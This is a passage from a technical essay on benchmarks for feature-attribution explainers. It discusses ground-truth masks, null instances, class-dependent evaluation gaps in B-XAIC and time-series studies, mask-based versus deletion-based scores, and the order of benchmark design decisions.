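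If a strip contains both AA and BB, changing the target class changes which cells are correct. If the builder has marked only AA, the benchmark has no ground truth for the target that depends on BB. Under a rule such as "contains an A", by contrast, the same cells matter for both targets and only their signs differ.

A per-class scheme has no null instances because it leaves out inputs without a pattern. A presence rule produces many, while a number rule may produce very few. Empty masks in a partial-coverage scheme can serve as null instances only if their class has no evidence of its own, but the normal posts in HateXplain do have such evidence.

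To test the signs of attributions, a benchmark needs evidence against the target class. In a per-class scheme, a second pattern provides this evidence as long as finding BB lowers the classifier's score for AA. In the "many" and "few" strips, every A raises one class's score and lowers the other's, so a researcher can check both signs on the same strip. With marks for only one class, a researcher can check that the marked parts get positive attributions for that class, but has no marked evidence against it.

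In a per-class scheme, scores can be compared fairly between classes if the patterns are similar in size and visibility and the classifier detects all of them. In a deciding-pattern scheme, the classes contain different amounts of the pattern, so a gap in scores may come from the data. In a partial-coverage scheme, one class gets a localisation score and the other gets at most a null score, which is on a different scale.

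The boron task in B-XAIC belongs in the last two columns, so it tests localisation on molecules that contain boron and tests for false highlights on the rest.

### What an average over inputs hides

In the boron task, 97.77% of the molecules are null instances. Suppose that an explainer nearly always finds the boron atom, with a subgraph score of 0.95, but produces a false peak in half of the null molecules, for a null score of 0.5. Another explainer gives every atom the same score, which earns a null score of 1 and a subgraph score of 0.5. Averaged over all molecules, they get

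$$0.9777\times 0.5+0.0223\times 0.95=0.51 \qquad 0.9777\times 1+0.0223\times 0.5=0.99$$

The constant explainer, which ignores the molecule, has a much higher average. On the ring-counting task, where only 1.34% of molecules are null, the same scores would average 0.51 for the constant explainer and 0.94 for the other. The constant explainer has the higher average whenever null instances make up more than 47% of the data, as they do in five of the seven B-XAIC tasks.

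Giving the two scores equal weight removes the effect of class sizes, but the constant explainer still scores slightly higher, at 0.75 against 0.725. The choice of weights can also change how real explainers rank. On the large-ring task, Proszewska and colleagues report a null score of 0.83 and a subgraph score of 0.77 for Deconvolution, and 0.98 and 0.59 for PGMExplainer. Equal weights put Deconvolution slightly ahead, at 0.80 against 0.79. Averaging over molecules puts PGMExplainer well ahead, at 0.96 against 0.83, and a constant explainer would score higher than both, at 0.97.

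Averages can also hide differences between classes when no input is null. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) documented this on real data without masks in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*. They used a deletion-based degradation score. They replaced the steps of a series one group at a time, starting with those the explainer scored highest, and recorded the probability of the predicted class after each replacement. They then repeated this starting with the lowest-scored steps. The degradation score is the average gap between the two probability curves, and it is positive when replacing the highest-scored steps first lowers that probability more.

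If a classifier detects only AA, a good explanation of its output on an AA strip gets the maximum score of 1 when two cells are removed. On a BB strip, removing cells never changes the output, so every explanation gets 0. The average is 0.5, which looks like a moderately good result in both classes.

Baer and colleagues propose subtracting half the difference between the two class scores from the average. Here that gives 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. When the two classes are equally common, the adjusted score equals the lower class score. One of their experiments used FordA, a standard collection of 500-step series. Integrated gradients had an average score of 0.173 and an adjusted score of 0.000, so one class must have scored about 0.35 and the other about 0. The adjustment reveals the gap, but it doesn't show whether the explainer, the classifier or the deletion test is responsible. In the AA and BB example,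 it penalises an explainer that made no mistakes.

The study suggests that the replacement values partly cause the gaps in scores between classes. If a network associates values near zero with one class, replacing steps with zeros can strengthen its prediction of that class even when the explainer has chosen the right steps. Picking the replacement with the highest average score doesn't solve this, because the most effective replacements often had the largest gaps between classes.

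### Eight data sets with known windows

In the follow-up study *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) used synthetic data so they could compare deletion-based scores with masks. They built eight data sets of 150-step series, each with 1,000 series for training, 300 for validation and 300 for testing. Every series is random noise plus a level shift, pulse, sine wave or ramp at a random position. Within a data set, this added feature has the same shape in both classes.

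Four of the data sets use a strength rule, where the feature lasts 60 steps in both classes but is twice as strong in class 1. The other four use a length rule, where the feature is equally strong in both classes but lasts 30 steps in class 0 and 60 in class 1. All eight are deciding-pattern data sets, and both classes have masks.

The researchers trained two networks, ResNet and InceptionTime, on each data set. Accuracy was at least 0.90 in every case except InceptionTime on pulses of different strength, where it was 0.72. They then explained the predicted class with plain gradients, integrated gradients and feature occlusion, which replaces parts of the series and measures the change in output.

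For the mask-based score, they used the precision-recall area with a correction for mask size. An uninformative explainer gets an area equal to the prevalence, the share of steps that are marked, so a class with longer windows has an advantage. The correction is

$$\text{corrected score}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{prevalence}}{1-\text{prevalence}}$$

A raw score of 0.6 becomes (0.6 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.5 when 20% of the steps are marked, and (0.6 − 0.4)/0.6 = 0.33 when 40% are. After this rescaling, uninformative explanations get about 0 and perfect ones get 1, however many steps are marked.

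For the deletion-based score, they replaced as many steps as the feature contains, with either zeros or fresh noise.

Class 1, which had the stronger or longer feature, had the higher mask-based score on seven of the eight data sets, while class 0 had the higher deletion-based score on six. The two measures ranked the classes in opposite order on five data sets: pulses, sine waves and ramps of different strength, and sine waves and ramps of different length.

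The table below averages their published results over the three explainers. Mask-based scores are also averaged over both networks, and deletion-based scores over both kinds of replacement. The table leaves out the two data sets with level shifts, where the measures agreed on the order of the classes. Each cell gives class 0 first, then class 1.

| Feature and difference | Mask-based score | Deletion-based score, ResNet | Deletion-based score, InceptionTime |
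|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse, strength | 0.31, 0.46 | 0.54, −0.08 | 0.27, 0.02 |
| Sine, strength | 0.22, 0.53 | 0.50, 0.07 | 0.37, 0.43 |
| Ramp, strength | 0.21, 0.32 | 0.43, −0.04 | 0.14, 0.41 |
| Pulse, length | 0.22, 0.47 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.12, 0.42 |
| Sine, length | 0.29, 0.42 | 0.56, −0.01 | 0.26, 0.34 |
| Ramp, length | 0.11, 0.16 | 0.17, −0.08 | 0.16, 0.14 |

Most of the conflict comes from ResNet, for which deletion favours class 0 in all six rows. For InceptionTime, deletion favours class 0 in only two rows, one of which is for the data set the network had not learned well. This difference, which is lost in the averages over networks, suggests that the conflict depends on what each network learned as well as on the two measures.

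The measures also agreed poorly on individual series. Their rank correlation, calculated separately for each class of each data set, ranged from −0.18 to 0.291. Both extremes came from sine waves, the lowest from class 0 when strength differed and the highest from class 1 when length differed.

Baer and colleagues say the scores disagree because the mask-based score measures whether an explainer locates the feature, while the deletion-based score measures how sensitive the network is to the steps the explainer selected. Because both scores differ between classes, they conclude that the explainers really work better for some classes. They rule out classifier bias because the networks were accurate.

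Accuracy is weak evidence here because the noise in these data sets also differs between classes. The researchers standardise each series, which shrinks the noise more when the feature is stronger. With sine waves of different strength, the noise outside the window has a standard deviation of about 0.91 in class 0 and 0.75 in class 1. A network could use that difference as a shortcut, and the mask would then miss part of what drives its output.

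The class rule may also explain some of the gap in mask-based scores. If a network measures the strength of the feature, a weak feature is evidence against class 0, much like the single A in a "few" strip. A perfect signed attribution would then rank the marked steps low in class 0. Removing the weak feature would not change the prediction, so class 1 should have the higher deletion-based score. This pattern fits InceptionTime in four of the six rows but does not fit ResNet at all.

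### What the correction for mask size leaves in place

The correction fixes the score of an uninformative explainer, but it does not make two classes equally difficult. In the four data sets that differ in strength, both classes have masks of 60 steps, so the correction cannot change which class scores higher. The gap between 0.22 and 0.53 for sine waves must have another cause.

The correction also leaves a penalty for finding only part of a long window. Suppose that an explainer gives a score of 1 to 15 marked steps and 0 to all other steps:

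| Marked steps | Share of the mask found | Raw precision-recall area | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 of 150 | 1/2 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 60 of 150 | 1/4 | 0.55 | 0.25 |

In this example, the corrected score equals the share of the mask that the explainer found. If the network needs only 15 steps, the two explanations are equally good, but the class with the longer window gets half the score.

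This may have happened with level shifts of different length, the only data set on which class 1 had the lower mask-based score. Baer and colleagues point out that explainers tend to highlight the edges of a shift, where the level changes. A long shift has as many edges as a short one, so they make up a smaller share of its mask. Averaged over networks and explainers, the corrected score was 0.09 for the short shifts and 0.01 for the long ones.

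### Why masks and deletion can disagree

Redundant evidence is one reason. *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* (2026) describes an image that a network classifies correctly from either the highlighted region alone or the rest of the image alone. Deleting the highlighted region first has little effect on the prediction, so the explanation gets a poor deletion-based score even though the region is sufficient for the prediction. The same happens with the "at least one" classifier when a strip has two As and the explanation highlights only one.

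A trained network can also respond to deletion in ways that the class rule doesn't predict. Proszewska and colleagues computed exact Shapley values by deleting atoms. These values matched the halogen masks almost perfectly but had an AUROC of only 0.10 for some molecules in the screening-substructure task. Explainer error can't account for the low score, because the values are exact for this network and this way of deleting atoms. Either the network had not learned the intended rule properly, or it responded oddly to molecules with missing atoms.

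Researchers can check the second possibility by deleting evidence in more than one way. *GRAIL* (2026), a study of time-series explanations, replaces evidence once with neutral values, which may not resemble real data, and once with regenerated values that do. If an explainer does well only with the neutral values, its score may depend on how the network responds to unrealistic inputs. *GRAIL* reports localisation separately.

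Choosing the higher score would defeat the purpose of using two. If the mask-based score is low and the deletion-based score is high, the explainer may be correctly highlighting a shortcut. If the mask-based score is high and the deletion-based score is low, the cause may be redundant copies, a default class, or an explainer that highlights the pattern without using the classifier. The classifier checks described in the previous section can help tell these cases apart.

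### Evaluation without masks

Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, drop masks altogether and use four measures for explanations of graph networks:

- Stability is how similar the explanations are when the explainer runs twice on the same input.
- Effective compactness is the number of changes, made in the explainer's order and capped at 100, that it takes to change the prediction.
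- Pertinence is how often removing parts in the explainer's order lowers the output more than removing them in a random order.
- Time is how long the explainer takes.

If K is the effective compactness, C(k) the output after k removals in the explainer's order, and C_j(k) the output after k removals in the j-th of N random orders, then

$$\text{pertinence}=\frac{1}{NK}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}\big[C(k)<C_j(k)\big]$$

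The researchers tested eight explainers on ten tasks, producing about two million explanations, and scored node features and links separately. They recommend Input×Gradient, which multiplies each input value by its gradient, as the default. For node classification, its feature explanations had an average pertinence of 0.94, and it took 25 changes to alter the prediction. GraphMask, which learns which messages between nodes it can remove, had a pertinence of 0.52, and it took 83 changes.

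This approach works on private data with no known patterns, and on regression tasks, where the output is a number instead of a class. It also doesn't assume that the network follows the builder's rule. But it provides no independent right answer. Nerini and colleagues say that their measures test consistency with the model's behaviour, not correctness about the world. On BA-2Motifs, an explainer could get a high pertinence for a network that counts links, and a reader couldn't tell from the score that the network had ignored the houses and rings.

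Even a correct explanation can have a pertinence score low enough to be rejected. This happens with the strip that has two As and the classifier that needs at least one. If an explanation ranks both As first, removing its top two cells changes the prediction. Removing only one cell gives the same output whichever cell it is, which counts as a failure because it is a tie. Removing both As does better than removing 44 of the 45 possible pairs of cells. The explanation's pertinence is therefore (0 + 44/45)/2, or 0.49. Nerini and colleagues recommend rejecting anything below 0.5, though they acknowledge that ties can push scores below that level.

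On a blank strip, no removal changes the "absent" prediction, so every explainer gets a pertinence of 0, whether it returns equal scores or a false peak. This matters for the recommended default, Input×Gradient, which has an average null score of only 0.54 for atoms in B-XAIC.

### The order of design decisions

A benchmark builder should first decide what question the benchmark is meant to answer, because each later choice limits what it can measure. For example, choosing AUROC first excludes inputs with empty masks, so the benchmark can no longer show whether an explainer marks evidence where there is none.

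| Question | Class rule | Coverage | Metric | Report separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the explainer find the pattern? | a pattern of similar size for each class | masks in every class | corrected precision-recall area | each class |
| Does the explanation follow the target class? | a pattern for each class, plus inputs with two patterns | masks for every target | AUROC against the target's own mask | each target |
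| Does the explainer invent evidence? | one pattern, present or absent | masks for positives, and null instances coded as such | AUROC for positives, a test for false peaks on null instances | positives and null instances |
| Does it get the sign right? | number of copies | masks in both classes | signed scores for a fixed target | inputs above and below the threshold |

The class rule comes next and determines which shortcuts are possible. The builder should test the trained classifier for these shortcuts before scoring any explainer. If the classifier has learned one, the builder needs to change the data, because a different metric will not make the mask match what the classifier uses. For the second question in the table, the training data should also include inputs with two patterns, as BA-Neg does.

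The class rule only partly determines coverage, so the benchmark builder should record each mask's target class and why each empty mask is empty.

The metric has to suit both the masks and the explainer. Masks that include every copy suit Shapley values better than they suit deletion effects, and masks of different sizes need the correction above. For null instances, the builder should check the outlier rule against exact Shapley values where computing them is feasible.

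Scores should be reported separately for each class, as OpenGraphXAI does. For each class, the report should state the number of inputs, the classifier's accuracy, how the researcher handled undefined scores, and what a random and a constant explainer would score. Anyone who needs a single number can then weight the classes to match their own data. For a chemist who expects boron in one molecule out of three, the explainer that finds boron in the boron example would average 0.65 and the constant one 0.83, because the first explainer loses more from its false peaks than it gains from better localisation.
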